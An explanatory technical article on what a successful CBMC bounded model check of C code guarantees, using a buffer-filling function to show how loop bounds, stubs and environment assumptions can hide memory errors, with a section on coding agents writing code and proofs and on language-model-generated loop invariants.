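# Bounded model checking of C code written by AI agents: what it guarantees and which assumptions can fail unnoticed

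## What does a successful bounded model check of C code establish?

Bounded model checking is an automatic method for finding errors in a program, or for showing that errors of a chosen kind cannot occur within stated limits. A tool translates everything the program could do up to a fixed depth into one logical formula, and a solver then searches for an execution that contains an error. The most widely used such tool for C is CBMC, the C Bounded Model Checker, from Carnegie Mellon University. Clarke and Kroening (2003) presented it in *ANSI-C Bounded Model Checker User Manual* as a tool for older and embedded C code, much of it safety-critical. CBMC now ships with several Linux distributions, and Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023) report in *The C Bounded Model Checker* that thousands of developers have used it on real software, including the Linux kernel.

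C needs such tools more than most languages do because it doesn't stop a program from writing outside the memory it was allocated, for example by putting a seventeenth byte into a sixteen-byte buffer. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (Amusuo, Patil and colleagues, 2025) attributes up to 70% of the high-severity vulnerabilities in C and C++ code to such memory-safety errors. An out-of-bounds read caused the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which hit 8.5 million machines. Amazon Web Services, Arm and Ant Group all use bounded model checking to check for these errors.

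Coding agents add a newer reason to check code automatically. These are language models that read and edit files, run tools and revise their work with little human input, and they can write C faster than anyone can read it carefully. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) links rapid AI code generation to rising demand for automatic assurance. Bounded model checks are fast enough to keep up. In the paper's sample of 2,005 checks from 24 open-source C and Rust projects, the median run took 0.62 seconds. But a successful result holds only under choices that someone made before the solver started, and CBMC's final line, "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL", doesn't list them.

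### A component and its unit proof

A short C example shows all of these choices. The function `load` fills a buffer. It calls `read_count`, which is defined in another file, to get the number of bytes to write.

```c
/* load.c */
#include <stddef.h>
#include <stdint.h>

size_t read_count(void);         /* body in another file */

void load(uint8_t *dst) {
    size_t n = read_count();
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
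        dst[i] = 0;              /* stands in for real data */
}
```

`load` never compares `n` with the size of the buffer. If `dst` points to sixteen bytes, `load` stays within the buffer when `read_count` returns 16 or less, but overwrites the memory after it when `read_count` returns 17.

Engineers check one component at a time, meaning the function under test and whichever of its callees they analyse with it, and describe the rest of the program by hand. Giving CBMC the whole program, including the real `read_count`, would be ideal, but on large programs the solver runs out of time or memory. Small programs can be hard too. Clarke and Kroening's manual describes a program that multiplies two 8-bit numbers by shifting and adding, then compares the result with ordinary multiplication. The formula had only about 1,400 variables, but the solver used at the time took 12 minutes to solve it.

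The description is a *unit proof*. It fixes the scope (the functions whose real code goes into the check), the loop bounds (how far CBMC unrolls each loop) and the environment model (everything taken for granted about callers, excluded functions, global state and hardware). At its centre is a *harness*, a small C function that sets up arbitrary inputs, restricts them where necessary and calls the component. For `load` it can look like this:

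```c
/* load_harness.c */
#include <stddef.h>
#include <stdint.h>

void load(uint8_t *dst);
size_t nondet_size_t(void);      /* any value of the type */

size_t read_count(void) {        /* stub */
    size_t n = nondet_size_t();
    __CPROVER_assume(n <= 16);
    return n;
}

void harness(void) {
    uint8_t dst[16];
    load(dst);
}
```

```
cbmc load.c load_harness.c --function harness --unwindset load.0:17
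```

CBMC treats a function whose name starts with `nondet` as a source of arbitrary values, so `n` begins as any number a `size_t` can hold. The `__CPROVER_assume` line then discards every execution in which `n` exceeds 16. The result is a *stub*, a simple replacement for the real `read_count`, that can return any value from 0 to 16. CBMC's *CHANGELOG* shows that since version 6.0 a call to a function without a body counts as a failed check, so some replacement is necessary. The buffer is a local array because current versions let `malloc` return a null pointer by default, according to Debian's *cbmc* manual page, and a harness that called `malloc(16)` would need one more assumption to exclude that.

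The bound of 17 looks like a slip, but it is right. CBMC counts tests of the loop condition, and a loop always gets one more test than it has passes, namely the test that ends it. CBMC's *What is loop unwinding?* states the rule as passes plus one, and Diffblue's *Understanding Loop Unwinding*, a chapter of the tool's manual, gives the example of a 100-pass loop that needs a limit of 101. Sixteen passes need 17. (A companion tool, goto-instrument, takes an option with the same name and counts passes, so the number does not carry over.)

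### From C to a formula

CBMC first reduces the program to a few kinds of simple statements, mainly assignments, function calls, assumptions, assertions and conditional jumps. It then inserts checks automatically. For `dst[i] = 0`, it adds assertions that `dst` points to live memory and that position `i` lies inside the object it points to. Since version 6.0, the pointer and array-bounds checks have been on by default, along with checks for division by zero, signed overflow and a few other errors.

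Loops go next. CBMC replaces the loop in `load` by nested copies of its body, each behind the loop condition:

```c
if (0 < n) {
    dst[0] = 0;
    if (1 < n) {
        dst[1] = 0;
        if (2 < n) {
            /* and so on, down to the bound */
        }
    }
}
```

At the bottom it places an unwinding assertion, a check that fails if the loop could run past its bound.

The result still isn't a formula, because program variables change and mathematical variables don't. CBMC gets around this by giving a variable a new name at every assignment. Clarke and Kroening's example is the statement `i = j++`, which becomes two equations, `i1 = j0` and `j1 = j0 + 1`, with the old and new values of `j` under separate names. Applied to `load`, and somewhat simplified, the renaming gives:

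```
n1 <= 16                         from the stub
i1 = 0
g1 = (i1 < n1)                   is there a first pass?
    check:  g1 implies i1 < 16
i2 = i1 + 1
g2 = g1 and (i2 < n1)            is there a second?
    check:  g2 implies i2 < 16
...
```

The variables `g1`, `g2` and so on are guards. Each one records whether execution reaches its copy of the body, so a check applies only to executions that reach that copy.

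CBMC now joins the equations together and adds the claim that some check fails. Kolyakov and colleagues write the general form as

```
Φ(τ) = E(τ) ∧ ¬P(τ)
```

where τ is an execution, E(τ) holds if τ is possible within the loop bounds b and the environment model M, and P(τ) holds if τ respects the property. (They attach b and M to E as subscripts.) In words: executions within bounds b and model M, and not property P. CBMC spells the formula out bit by bit, so that a 32-bit integer becomes 32 true-or-false variables, and gives it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make such a formula true.

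If those values exist, the formula is *satisfiable*, and the values describe a concrete execution that breaks the property. CBMC translates them into a step-by-step trace called a *counterexample*. Otherwise, the formula is *unsatisfiable*, and the property holds for every execution in the model.

For `load`, a write outside the buffer would require `i >= 16`, `i < n` and `n <= 16` to hold together. No values of `i` and `n` satisfy all three, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and CBMC reports success. The first condition comes from the property, since a violation means an index past the end. The second comes from the loop and the third from the stub. Without the stub's condition, the proof fails. If an engineer lets the stub return 17 and raises the loop bound to 18, the solver finds `n = 17` and `i = 16`, a write one byte past the end.

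Kroening and colleagues give an even smaller example, a function that computes the absolute value of an integer. With the overflow check on, the solver took about 4 milliseconds to find the one bad input, −2,147,483,648, whose positive counterpart does not fit in a signed 32-bit integer. They also ran an older version of CBMC, 5.12, on the same function without that check. The function contained no assertions, so CBMC had nothing to verify, and it printed "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL". Current versions turn the overflow check on by default. Even so, CBMC can print this message either because it proved the properties it was given or because it was given none.

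### What the success message means

For `load`, a success comes to this:

> Under the environment model, every call to `read_count` returns a number from 0 to 16 and has no other effect, and every caller of `load` passes a pointer to 16 writable bytes. If this model is accurate, no execution of `load` (the scope) that tests the loop condition at most 17 times (the loop bound) accesses memory outside the buffer or fails any other enabled check (the properties).

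These conditions do not all carry the same risk. The loop bound is harmless here because the unwinding assertion passed, which shows that no execution with `n` at most 16 exceeds the bound. The properties are narrow, since a version of `load` that wrote nothing would also pass, but CBMC can at least print a list of them. The environment model is the riskiest condition because CBMC assumes it is correct and, in this run, cannot compare it with the rest of the program. CBMC's training guide says that assumptions in the harness "become part of the proof" and that a developer may want to test that they hold wherever the program calls the function.

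The result also depends on CBMC itself working correctly, which is a reasonable assumption but not a certainty. Kroening and colleagues ran 22 versions of the tool, from 2011 to 2020, on public benchmarks. In the category with the most intricate use of dynamic memory, they still counted one wrong answer in versions from 5.9 on. Problems are much more likely to come from the choices made in the unit proof.

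A test of `load` would run the function with one count, say 8, and show only that this execution behaves correctly. The training guide illustrates the difference with a function that sorts the integers from 0 to 99 into quartiles. A unit test with the input 1 passes. If the initial value is removed, CBMC considers every integer and finds that for −2,147,483,547 the function returns 0 where the test expects 1. A tester could match the model checker on `load` by running it seventeen times, once per count, but a single unrestricted 32-bit input would already require more than four billion runs.

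One advantage of tests, however, is that they can use the real `read_count`. If that function sometimes returns 20, a test of the complete program might trigger the overflow. The unit proof can't detect this overflow because it replaces `read_count` with a stub.

Fuzzing is similar to testing in that a fuzzer runs the compiled program on many generated inputs and checks for crashes. Each crash is a real execution, whereas a CBMC counterexample may not be, because Kolyakov and colleagues point out that a model which is too permissive produces violations the real program never commits. When a fuzzer finds nothing, the result is only known to cover the executions it ran. Amusuo, Patil and colleagues mention an earlier comparison on benchmark programs in which bounded model checking found defects better than fuzzing or testing did. They add that the comparison left out loop bounds and incorrect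 models, both of which hinder detection in real software.

Unbounded proofs are at the other end, and people construct them with deductive verifiers or interactive theorem provers. To prove `load` safe for buffers of any length, an engineer would require that `dst` have room for `n` bytes and would supply a loop invariant, a statement that stays true from one pass to the next, such as `i <= n`. This takes expertise and manual work that CBMC mostly avoids. The extra generality would add little here, because 17 tests of the loop condition cover every pass the stub permits, so the bounded check is already complete within the model. An unbounded proof would remove the dependence on loop bounds, but it would still depend on the environment because it would need a statement about what `read_count` returns.

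### Silent violations

Suppose someone edits `read_count` so that it can return 20, but changes neither `load.c` nor the harness. CBMC builds the same formula as before and again reports "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL", even though the real program can write four bytes past the end of the buffer. This is a *silent violation*, meaning that an assumption of the unit proof is false of the real program but the checker still reports success.

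By contrast, changing `i < n` to `i <= n` in `load`, which is inside the scope, makes the next run fail because CBMC reads that line on every run. The danger is in facts that are written into the unit proof once and that CBMC never rechecks.

A small error in an assumption can hide a bug. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like `load`, in which a loop runs one pass too many over a ten-element array. One stub for the function that supplies the count returns values below 10 and hides the bug, while another returns values up to and including 10 and exposes it. The stubs differ by a single equals sign, and a reviewer who doesn't know what the real function returns can't tell which is right.

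### Who wrote the code, and who wrote the proof

How likely a silent violation is, and who might catch it, depends on what the agent wrote.

**The agent wrote the code.** In this case a person wrote the unit proof, perhaps years ago, and an agent now changes the program. The harness records what that person knew, and CBMC applies its checks to any new version of `load`. The risk comes from edits outside `load`. An agent asked to support longer messages may change `read_count` or a caller without opening the harness, and the proof will still pass even though its assumptions no longer match the program.

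Writing proofs takes long enough that it is tempting to delegate the job to an agent. Amusuo, Patil and colleagues wrote 73 unit proofs for four embedded operating systems, and on average a proof took 87 minutes to develop and 61 seconds to run. When an agent writes the proof for C code that people wrote, it has to work out what `read_count` can return, which those people may well know already. The agent may add the line `n <= 16` after carefully reading the other file, or because the check fails without it. The text in the harness and the success in the log are the same in either case.

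When the agent wrote both `load` and the stub for `read_count`, there may be no independent statement of what the component can rely on. If the agent wrongly assumes that the count never exceeds 16, it can omit the size check from `load` and write the same limit into the stub. The solver will then correctly report that `load` and the stub are compatible, but this is little evidence about the real `read_count`, because the same mistake led to both the missing check and the stub's limit.

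There is still little evidence about the last two arrangements. Kolyakov and colleagues searched the commit histories of their 24 projects for signs of AI assistance and found them in three, covering 5.2% of the 2,005 checks, though they note that the search would miss unattributed use. Most of the work they measured was therefore done by people, who could have asked a colleague what `read_count` returns.

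## What does a loop bound leave unchecked?

The bound of 17 did no harm in the proof of `load` because CBMC also checked that no execution went past it. Without that check, a bound can hide any error that lies deeper in the loop. The value of a success therefore depends on what stands at the bottom of the unrolled code. Some executions may get there with the loop condition, `cond`, still true, and CBMC can treat them in three ways:

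- `assert(!cond)` is the unwinding assertion, which reports them as a failure.
- `assume(!cond)` is an unwinding assumption. CBMC drops every execution that would go on.
- With nothing there, execution continues after the loop as if the loop had finished. The option for this is `--partial-loops`.

When a user turns the unwinding assertion off, CBMC falls back on the assumption, as the unrolled example in DePaul University's *CBMC Algorithm* shows.

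Lourenço, Frade and Pinto, in *A Generalized Program Verification Workflow Based on Loop Elimination and SA Form*, proved what the assertion and the assumption each guarantee, using a small language with while loops. With the assertion, if the check succeeds at any one bound, the result also holds for the original program, however long it runs, and the program is shown to terminate. However, some correct programs fail the check at every bound. Their example counts a positive number `x` down to zero, and for any bound, some `x` is larger. In C the largest `int` is 2,147,483,647, so a sufficient bound exists, but unrolling a loop two billion times is impractical.

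With the assumption, a correct program passes at every bound, so a failure always points to a real error, at least within the environment model, but a success rules out only errors within the bound. Lourenço and colleagues also prove that every error is exposed by some high enough bound, but this is little help to someone who doesn't know how high that is.

The assumption has a worse effect on code after the loop. Diffblue's manual gives an example in which a loop of 10,000 passes is followed by `assert(0)`, an assertion that fails whenever execution reaches it. With a small bound, CBMC reports success because no execution gets past the loop to reach the assertion. This is called a *vacuous result*. `--partial-loops` makes the assertion reachable again, but the later code then starts from the state of an unfinished loop. A counterexample found this way may be impossible in the real program,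 and a success doesn't account for what the missing passes would have done.

### The running example with a bound of 10

Suppose that `read_count` can return 20 and that the stub correctly allows this, with `n <= 20` in place of `n <= 16`. The buffer still has 16 bytes, so the first bad write is at index 16, on the seventeenth pass. An engineer picks a bound of 10 and turns the unwinding assertion off:

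```
cbmc load.c load_harness.c --function harness \
     --unwindset load.0:10 --no-unwinding-assertions
```

CBMC checks the writes up to index 9, drops every execution that would go further, and reports success. Any bound up to 16 gives the same answer. Without the last option, the result is a failure:

```
[load.unwind.0] line 9 unwinding assertion loop 0: FAILURE
```

This line means only that the loop can run longer than the bound allows. It would also appear if the stub returned at most 16 and `load` were safe, so it doesn't indicate the overflow. The *Loop unwinding* tutorial from model-checking has a similar example, a program that fills an array of arbitrary length with zeros and reads it back. The program's assertion about the zeros is correct, and the program passes with `--unwind 11`, but it fails when the unwinding assertion is enabled.

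The right response for `load` is to raise the bound to 21, so that CBMC finds the bad write. But turning off the assertion or lowering the stub's limit to 9 also makes the failure go away.

| Stub returns up to | Bound | Unwinding assertion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | off | success, overflow missed |
| 20 | 10 | on | failure: the loop can run longer |
| 20 | 21 | on | failure: write at index 16 |
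| 9 | 10 | on | success, overflow missed |

The error in the last row is the hardest to notice because every check is enabled and passes. It is in the environment model rather than the loop bound, so the unwinding assertion can't detect it.

### Which versions check the bound

CBMC's developers have twice changed whether the unwinding assertion is on by default. In 2003 it was on, and Clarke and Kroening offered a switch to disable it for loops with no useful limit. The manual page for CBMC 4.7, from June 2014, still lists only the switch that turns it off. By version 5.12 the assertion was off by default, and Kroening and colleagues add `--unwinding-assertions` to their command. Version 6.0 turned it on again. According to CBMC's changelog, the same release also turned it on for goto-instrument and for JBMC, the Java version of the tool.

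From 6.0 onwards, the unwinding assertion is on by default. `--no-unwinding-assertions` turns it off explicitly, but `--no-standard-checks` also turns it off, because it is one of the standard checks listed on Debian's manual page. A person or agent who uses `--no-standard-checks` to suppress an unwanted overflow warning also loses the check on every loop bound.

Older versions remained in use for some time. Fedora's package list has CBMC 5.95.1 for Fedora 41 and 6.4.1 for Fedora 42. With a bound of 10, the stub at 20 and no further options, `load` passes on Fedora 41 and fails on Fedora 42. CBMC's training page recommends always passing `--unwinding-assertions`, which is still good advice because version 6 ignores the flag when the check is already on.

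According to the CProver manual, CBMC issues a warning when a run sets a bound without unwinding assertions or uses `--partial-loops`. A script that looks only for "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" will miss this warning. Some other limits have no unwinding assertion of their own. For example, `--depth` stops each path after a given number of instructions, and Kroening and colleagues caution that a success under this option doesn't necessarily prove the program correct.

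### Recursion

A recursive function needs a bound for the same reason a loop does. CBMC copies the function's body into each call up to the limit and places an unwinding assertion at the end. `load` could do its work this way:

```c
void load_from(uint8_t *dst, size_t i, size_t n) {
    if (i < n) {
        dst[i] = 0;
        load_from(dst, i + 1, n);
    }
}
```

Recursion is easier to overlook than a loop because users usually set bounds by running `--show-loops` and giving each listed loop a number, and recursive functions aren't on that list. Schrammel (2020), one of CBMC's developers, confirmed the omission on the tool's support forum and explained that `--unwindset` still works if the user gives the function's name in place of a loop name, as in `--unwindset load_from:20`. If the unwinding assertion is on, CBMC reports a failure when the bound is too low for a forgotten recursion.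 If it is off, CBMC drops the deeper calls, just as it drops the later passes of a loop.

### Choosing a bound

Loops with a fixed count need the least attention. For `for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)`, CBMC works out each value of `i` as it unrolls and stops when the condition becomes false. This works even if the loop might break early. In `for (int i = 0; i < 5; i += step)` with an arbitrary `step`, CBMC can't work out the value of `i`, so it keeps unrolling until someone stops it. A general `--unwind 10` applies to every loop, including a fixed loop of 100 passes that CBMC would otherwise finish on its own.

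Most loops in systems code depend on the length of some data, like the one in `load`. The harness has to limit that length, and the loop bound must match the limit. CBMC's training page recommends using one constant for both, so that they change together. The harness assumes `length < LENGTH` and the build file sets the loop bound to `LENGTH`, which also allows for the final test that exits the loop.

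Some searches need a much lower bound. Kroening and colleagues check a binary search over 16 elements with a bound of 6, because each pass at least halves the range and nothing is left to search after five passes. In 2003, Clarke and Kroening gave a bound of 5 for the same function, equal to the number of passes, so a bound from an old script may be one too low.

A linked list has no length variable to limit, so the harness has to limit its length. If the harness builds at most ten nodes, a loop over the list needs an unwinding bound of 11. CBMC can also create an arbitrary list as input, but its option `--max-nondet-tree-depth` truncates the list by setting the pointers at a chosen level to null. The unwinding assertion may then pass only because the test lists are short.

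String functions run until they find a terminating zero byte. If a 16-byte buffer contains one, `strlen` makes at most 15 passes and needs a bound of 16. Kroening and colleagues describe a login program whose input loop copies characters into a 16-byte buffer until the user presses Enter. With a bound of 20, CBMC finds the overflow at index 16, as it would in `load`. No bound covers every input, though, because the user can always type one more character. For loops like this, and for a server's `while (1)`, a bounded check can find bugs but can't prove that there are none.

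### Why full coverage is not enough

It is tempting to choose a bound by raising it until the checker has reached every line. Martin (2021), in *Detecting deep bugs with CBMC*, asked the support forum about a loop that shows the problem:

```c
int x = 0;
while (1) {
    if (nondet_bool())
        x = x + 1;
    assert(x != 1000);
}
```

The first pass through the loop can reach every line, but the assertion can't fail before the thousandth pass. `load` behaves the same way. With a bound of 10, CBMC reaches every line and covers both outcomes of the loop condition, but the bad write is still seven passes away. Coverage records which code the checker reached, but an overflow depends on the variables' values when that code runs.

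Low coverage is still a useful warning. If no execution gets past a loop, the lines after it show up as unreached, which would expose the `assert(0)` that passes vacuously in Diffblue's example. But CBMC's coverage mode doesn't work with unwinding assertions, so a user who wants both has to run the tool twice.

### Proofs without a loop bound

A bounded search can be complete if it goes deep enough. Pirzada, Bhayat and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Invariants for Bounded Model Checking Without Loop Unrolling*, write the search to depth k as a formula over program states:

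```
I(s0) ∧ T(s0,s1) ∧ ... ∧ T(sk-1,sk) ∧ (¬φ(s0) ∨ ... ∨ ¬φ(sk))
```

A solution is a sequence of states in which `s0` is a possible starting state, each state leads to the next, and at least one state breaks the property φ. If no solution exists, φ holds for k steps. If k has also reached the *completeness threshold*, the depth beyond which a longer search reaches no new states, φ holds forever.

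A passing unwinding assertion shows that the bound has reached this point, because no execution goes deeper. Some endless loops have a low threshold too:

```c
int x = 0;
while (1) {
    x = (x == 2) ? 0 : x + 1;
    assert(x != 5);
}
```

Here `x` cycles through 1, 2 and 0, so three passes cover every case. Thresholds are rarely this small or this easy to find. A loop that steps through the values of a 32-bit counter may need billions of passes, and the solver can run out of time or memory long before that. According to CBMC's training page, one additional pass through a large loop body can move the running time from "okay" to "way too long".

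A loop invariant avoids counting passes altogether. King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, give the three conditions that it has to meet. It must hold when the loop starts. If it holds before a pass, it must hold after that pass. And when the loop ends, it must imply whatever the later code needs. For `load`, `i <= n` will do, and a tool can replace the whole loop by one arbitrary pass:

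```c
i = 0;
assert(i <= n);           /* true at the start */
i = nondet_size_t();      /* jump to any pass */
assume(i <= n);
if (i < n) {
    dst[i] = 0;           /* usual check: i < 16 */
    i = i + 1;
    assert(i <= n);       /* still true afterwards */
    assume(0);            /* nothing more to check here */
}
/* later code continues from here, with i == n */
```

The contents of `dst` also become arbitrary at the jump. If the stub returns at most 16, every assertion holds. If it can return up to 20, the solver can set `i = 16` and `n = 17` without working through the sixteen earlier passes.

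CBMC supports this through loop contracts. The CProver manual shows one for a binary search, where the programmer writes the invariant and an expression that must decrease on every pass, and goto-instrument inserts the checks. The programmer has to work out the invariant, which even for that short function must relate the lower limit, the upper limit, the array size and the midpoint.

*K-induction* requires less of the programmer. The checker first tests the property on the first k steps. Then, starting from an arbitrary state, it assumes the property holds for k steps in a row and tries to prove it for the next one. In the cycling loop, k = 1 fails because `x = 4` satisfies the assertion and leads to 5. The real program never reaches 4, but the arbitrary starting state allows it. The proof succeeds with k = 3 because any three allowed values leading to 5 would have to end in 3 and then 4,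 and no value of `x` leads to 3.

If the assertion excluded 1,000 instead of 5, k would have to be 998. The invariant `x <= 2` proves either assertion in one step, which is why tools often combine k-induction with invariants. CBMC's companion tool, goto-instrument, has supported k-induction since version 4.4, but Kroening and colleagues still list "limited support for unbounded verification" as CBMC's main weakness.

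### Invariants from language models

Proposing invariants is a good job for a language model because nobody has to trust the result. A false invariant fails either the check that it holds when the loop starts or the check that each iteration preserves it. One that is true but too weak makes the proof fail with a false alarm. Pirzada and colleagues give the example of a loop that increments `a` and `b` together until `a` reaches 10. With only the invariant `true`, the checker keeps no information about `b` and reports that it might still be 0. Both mistakes waste time, but neither produces a false success. A wrong limit in a stub can, because CBMC accepts the limit without checking it.

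Pirzada and colleagues built a system around this idea in 2024. A language model generated candidate invariants for C loops, and the theorem prover Vampire filtered out any it couldn't prove. ESBMC, a bounded model checker similar to CBMC, then used the rest instead of unrolling the loops. The survey *ESBMC* (2026) describes a version that sends rejected candidates back to the language model for another attempt.

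Results have improved quickly since then, though the tests differ too much to compare directly. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) reported that models produced verified invariants in at most 49% of cases. Much of the later work uses Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that generally needs an invariant for each loop. The agent in *AxDafny* (2026), running on Gemini-3.1-Pro, filled in the missing proof hints, including invariants, for 725 of 782 benchmark programs.

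Small models that run on an ordinary computer can learn the task too. King and Koutavas took correct invariants, damaged them in 26 ways, and trained models on the damaged versions together with the verifier's error messages. On 472 Dafny programs, first-attempt success rose from 8.1% to 50.8% for one model and from 9.3% to 53.6% for another. Invariants are still the hard part. In the Dafny repair system of *SkillForge* (2026), the step that writes them succeeded 64.7% of the time, the lowest rate of any step, compared with 88.2% for the step that diagnoses errors.

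C is harder because an invariant may also have to state what each pointer refers to and whether two pointers refer to overlapping memory. *ConVer* (2026) had three models write function contracts and invariants for C. The models succeeded on 37 to 43 of 45 fairly tidy programs, but on only two or three of six pointer-heavy programs that parse security certificates. They included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, which are not among the strongest models available, so these figures probably understate what is possible now.

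*SpecAgent* (2026) reports more encouraging results on real code. Its agent wrote specifications that let a verifier prove a large fraction of the target properties in a certificate parser and two embedded systems projects. The agent also did well on a separate set of loop-invariant problems. Two rival systems did much worse on that set, though they were competitive on some of the real code. The loop problems averaged 28 lines, so they are closer in size to `load` than to a certificate parser.

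## What does the check assume about callers, called functions and hardware?

The check tests loop invariants, but it does not test the limit `n <= 16` in the stub for `read_count`. It also does not test the rest of the environment model, such as the size of the buffer a caller passes or the value in a hardware register.

### How an assumption works

Assertions and assumptions each contain a condition, and neither affects an execution where that condition is true. When the condition is false, an assertion produces a counterexample, while an assumption discards the execution without reporting anything. A verification course at the University of Washington describes the discarded inputs as out of scope. In the formula E ∧ ¬P, assertions belong to P, the property, and assumptions belong to E, the executions under consideration. Adding an assumption can only remove executions from E, so it can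 make a failing check pass but cannot make a passing check fail.

The order of the lines matters. CPROVER Manual's *Modeling with Assumptions* gives this example:

```c
x = nondet_uint();
assert(x == 100);
__CPROVER_assume(x == 100);
```

The assertion fails because an assumption affects only the checks that come after it. An assumption also applies only to the exact expression it contains. In another of the manual's examples, a program picks two arbitrary positions `x` and `y` in a ten-element array, assumes `a[x] >= 0` and asserts `a[y] >= 0`. The assertion fails whenever `x` and `y` differ and `a[y]` is negative. A programmer who meant "every element is at least zero" gets a false alarm, but the mistake is at least visible.

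CBMC adds some assumptions of its own. According to Debian's manual page, it simplifies an empty endless loop, `while(1){}`, to `assume(0)`. Embedded code often halts in such a loop when an internal check fails:

```c
if (n > 16)
    while (1) { }
```

CBMC drops every execution that enters the loop, so it treats `n` as at most 16 in the code that follows. This is correct for memory safety, because a halted program writes nothing more. But the check would also pass a device that hangs on every long message.

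### Too loose and too tight

Suppose the real `read_count` can return any value from 0 to 17. When it returns 17, `load` writes one byte past the end of a 16-byte buffer. A 17-byte buffer would make the program safe. The table shows what CBMC reports for four versions of the stub. Each run uses a loop bound one higher than the stub's limit.

| Stub returns up to | 16-byte buffer (real overflow) | 17-byte buffer (safe) |
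|---|---|---|
| 10 | success, bug missed | success |
| 16 | success, bug missed | success |
| 17 | failure, correct | success |
| 20 | failure, correct | failure, false alarm |

A limit of either 10 or 16 is too tight to expose the bug, but a reviewer is more likely to accept 16 because it matches the buffer size.

The stub's limit of 20 is too loose. The check still finds the bug, but the solver may pick `n = 20` for the counterexample, a value the real function never returns. Someone who notices this may dismiss the report as a false alarm, although `n = 17` fails the same check. After the bug is fixed, the stub does cause a false alarm, and the proof keeps failing until someone lowers the limit.

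A successful check of `load` covers only the values the stub can return. If these include everything the real function can return, the result also holds when `load` calls the real function, at least as far as the return value goes. A stub can allow impossible values and leave out real ones at the same time. One that returns 1 to 20 allows values above the real maximum but leaves out 0, so it would hide a bug in the handling of empty messages.

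Engineers often start with a permissive model of the code's environment and add assumptions until the false alarms stop. CBMC's training guide does this with a function that receives a number from a network and asserts that it is positive. The first stub returns any integer, so the assertion fails. The guide then adds `__CPROVER_assume(msg > 0)` to the stub, on the assumption that this network carries only positive numbers, and the proof passes. That assumption may well be true, but the proof would also pass if the network carried zero or negative numbers.

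### Inputs and global state

In the harness for `load`, the claim about callers is easy to see in the line `uint8_t dst[16]`. Data structures can hide such claims in code that looks like routine setup. The training guide has an example in which a structure holds a size and a pointer. With shorter names, it is:

```c
buf_t *b = malloc(sizeof(*b));
b->data = malloc(b->size);
```

There is no assume statement here and `b->size` is arbitrary, but the recorded size always matches the real allocation unless the second `malloc` fails and leaves a null pointer. A component that trusts `b->size` will therefore pass, even if an attacker can send the real program a structure whose size field is too large. The guide asks whether anyone would want to assume that the sizes match in input from an adversary. Similarly, two buffers that a harness allocates separately never overlap, so the proof of a copying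 function may not cover a caller that passes overlapping buffers.

Some limits exist only to keep the solver fast. An engineer may restrict network packets to 1,024 bytes, and the result then holds for packets up to that size. The guide suggests that explaining these limits clearly to readers may be the hardest part of a proof.

Global variables need the same care as arguments. If the harness doesn't set them, globals defined in the included files start with their initial values, so the proof may cover only the first call after the program starts. In the guide's example, one function adds 1 to a global `counter`, which starts at zero, and returns its argument plus the counter. A second function calls it with `b` and asserts that the result is `b + 1`. The assertion holds on the first call but not the second. CBMC finds the failure when the harness gives `counter` an arbitrary value.

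The guide then weakens the assertion to "at least `b + 1`", but this can fail too, because an arbitrary `int` can be negative. If the counter starts at −5, the first function raises it to −4 and returns `b - 4`. The harness would have to assume that the counter is never negative and stays small enough not to overflow. Whether that is true depends on all the other code that changes the counter.

CBMC's option `--nondet-static` gives all global and static variables arbitrary starting values. This is a safer default for code that runs many times, but it causes more false alarms.

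### Stubs that return values and stubs that write

The stub for `read_count` can return a different value at each call. Suppose `load` called it twice, first to check that the count is at most 16 and then to set the length of the loop. A stub with a limit of 17 could return 16 the first time and 17 the second. CBMC would then report an error, which is a real bug if the real function reads a new message at each call, but a false alarm if it returns a stored number. For functions whose result depends only on their inputs, the CPROVER Manual's *Nondeterminism* describes the name prefix `__CPROVER_uninterpreted_`, which makes CBMC choose an arbitrary result but repeat it whenever the inputs are the same.

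C functions also return results by writing through pointers, and a stub that leaves out the write is dangerous. Here is `load` with a `read_count` that works this way:

```c
int read_count(size_t *out);     /* returns 0 if it worked */

void load(uint8_t *dst) {
    size_t n = 0;
    if (read_count(&n) != 0)
        return;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        dst[i] = 0;
}
```

A stub that returns an arbitrary `int` and does nothing else looks as loose as possible. But `n` stays at 0, the loop body never runs, and CBMC reports success for a buffer of any size. The unwinding assertion passes too. A better stub writes the count:

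```c
int read_count(size_t *out) {
    __CPROVER_assert(out != NULL, "out is not null");
    *out = nondet_size_t();
    __CPROVER_assume(*out <= 17);
    return nondet_int();
}
```

The assertion on the first line checks the caller, which is useful because the stub has replaced the real code that would have used the pointer. The training guide builds a stub for a cryptographic key generator along the same lines. It asserts that the pointers are not null and then uses `__CPROVER_havoc_object` to fill both keys with arbitrary data. ("Havoc" is the usual term for giving something an arbitrary value.)

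### Functions without a body

Before version 6.0, an engineer could leave the stub out. CBMC printed a warning that the function had no body, then assumed that each call could return any value and had no side effects. The training guide calls the assumption about side effects "a serious assumption", since almost every C function changes something.

The harmless part of this rule applied to the original `load`. `read_count` had no stub and could return any `size_t`, so the proof failed and someone had to look into it. In the pointer version, `n` stayed at 0 and the proof passed, with one warning line in the log.

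Current releases instead insert an always-failing assertion at the call. A regression test for function contracts in the 6.6.0 source code, Debian's *test.desc*, expects the message "undefined function should be unreachable: FAILURE". CBMC doesn't do this for `nondet` functions, or for common library functions, which it models itself. Its model of `getchar`, for example, returns an arbitrary character.

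The training guide still describes the old rule, and so does the CPROVER Manual's *Modeling Memory-mapped I/O*, a page last modified in February 2026. Anyone who follows them with a current version will get an unexpected failure. That failure is safer than the quickest fix, which is to give the missing function an empty body, as in `void update_table(void) { }`. The empty body brings back the assumption that the function has no side effects, this time without a warning.

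### Memory allocation

The same release changed how CBMC models `malloc`. In the older default model, allocation always succeeded. The training guide has a two-line program that allocates an integer and immediately stores 1 in it. The program passed with pointer checks alone but failed with `--malloc-may-fail` and `--malloc-fail-null` added, because the pointer could then be null. Both options are now on by default.

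A user can suppress the resulting failures with `--no-malloc-may-fail`, which assumes that the machine never runs out of memory. This is a strong assumption for a small embedded device. `--no-standard-checks`, which also disables the unwinding assertion, has the same effect on `malloc`.

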